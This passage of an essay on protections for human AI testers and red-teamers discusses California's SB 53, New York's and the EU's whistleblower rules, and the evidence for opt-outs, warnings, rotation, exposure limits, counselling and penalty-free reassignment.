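California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or use a contract to silence them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

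Under SB 53, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could rely on the Act to report that a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but not to report that her team is breaking down from overwork. The Act does not cover contractors or crowdworkers.

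SB 53 does not protect public statements like Coxon's either. He posted his warning publicly on a social network, and his job was training research. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors.

The Act protects reporting but contains no right to refuse a task. A company may not dismiss an evaluator for telling the attorney general that a test could cause a catastrophe, but if it then orders her to run the test and she declines, the Act does not protect her refusal. Two older California laws may help. One protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, and the other protects those who refuse work that violates a safety rule and creates a "real and apparent hazard" to them or their colleagues. It is doubtful that a month of working with abusive text would count as such a hazard.

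New York's general whistleblower law protects people who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 it has covered many independent contractors. A contractor in New York who refused to give an AI agent open access to the internet might have a case if she reasonably thought the agent could seriously hurt the public. Her case would be much weaker if she refused because the work was making her ill, since that is a danger to her and not to the public.

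The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees and self-employed contractors, and in some circumstances people who go public, for instance when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Like SB 53, the directive is about reporting, so testers who want to refuse work to protect their own health still depend mostly on general safety law, which works best against sudden physical dangers.

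### Which protections work

Legal protection for workers who refuse is patchy, so much depends on what employers and platforms offer voluntarily. Good evidence supports few of the usual measures.

An opt-out helps only if somebody enforces it. Workers in the *Worker Discretion Advised* sessions expected sensitive content to stop appearing once they had declined it. A platform representative remarked that asking workers whether they accept such content "gives the company or the employer some cover". Another explained that filtering by topic requires a large and accurately labelled collection of tasks. Three of the 11 workers preferred to decide task by task because a filter might leave them with too little work, while another was willing to lose the income to protect their mental health. Platforms could offer both a filter and task-by-task choice, but they would still need to give people who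 use the filter a fair share of the other tasks.

Warnings protect people less than designers tend to hope. A 2023 meta-analysis by Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that trigger warnings made people more anxious beforehand and barely changed how upset the material made them. The studies mostly concerned people reading or watching something, not paid workers deciding whether to take a job. Testers still need warnings, because nobody can consent to material they know nothing about. But a client's warning does not make the task any safer for those who accept it.

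Pendse and colleagues recommend varying red-teamers' assignments, by analogy with social workers. Whether this rotation reduces harm depends on how harm grows with exposure. Suppose a project involves 400 hours of violent material, which could be split between two people at 200 hours each or ten people at 40. If each hour does the same damage, using ten people shares the harm more fairly but leaves the total unchanged. If people can cope with 40 hours but not with 200, it prevents most of the harm. If the shock of the first few hours does most of the damage, it increases the total by exposing eight more people. Nobody knows which of these is true of red-teaming, so a company that rotates its staff should keep checking on everyone who has done the work, including those who have moved on.

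Exposure limits are hard to set for testers. Journalists who handle images of war sometimes think of them as a kind of radiation, with a dose to monitor, but testers have no way to measure their exposure. Hours worked are only a rough guide, since ten minutes of one conversation may be worse than a week of another. A limit is still better than letting people judge when to stop. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to continue after a session that had clearly raised their distress, and one task designer feared that the work numbs people until they stop noticing its effects. A limit that applies to everyone also protects anyone who is afraid to be the first to ask for a break. At AISI, a limit on working hours before a release might do more good than a limit on abusive text.

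The evidence on counselling is mixed, partly because the word covers so much. Psychological treatment helps many people who already have PTSD. But a Cochrane review of randomised trials found that debriefing everyone in a single session after a distressing event did not prevent PTSD, and in one trial people who had the session were more likely to have PTSD a year later. Most of those trials involved patients who had just survived accidents, assaults or similar events, so they do not rule out a benefit from the regular, informal conversations about the work that Pendse and colleagues have in mind. The trials are still a good reason not to make testers relive the worst parts of the work.

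Kim and colleagues offered a breathing exercise, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling. No participant reported lasting distress. But the researchers did not repeat the questionnaires after the breathing exercise or at the end of the week, so nobody can tell whether these measures helped or the distress would have faded anyway. An employer could find out more by offering support to everyone and measuring their distress after one, three and twelve months. The counsellors should be independent and should not tell managers who has come to see them. Counselling is also no substitute for reducing an impossible workload.

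The main purpose of reassignment without penalty is to make consent voluntary, so it does not need a clinical trial to justify it. An employee who declines a hazardous test should return to her normal work at the same pay, with her shares vesting on the same dates. A contractor should be paid for the hours already worked and remain eligible for the next project. A crowdworker who stops halfway should keep her platform rating, since a lower one would mean fewer tasks in the future.

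Employers can measure whether they keep a promise not to penalize people who decline hazardous tests. An outside auditor could compare the pay, promotions and share awards of those who declined with those of similar colleagues who took part, without giving their names to managers. A difference within a team of ten might be due to chance, but a persistent gap across several hundred evaluators over three or four years would suggest that refusing still puts people at a disadvantage.
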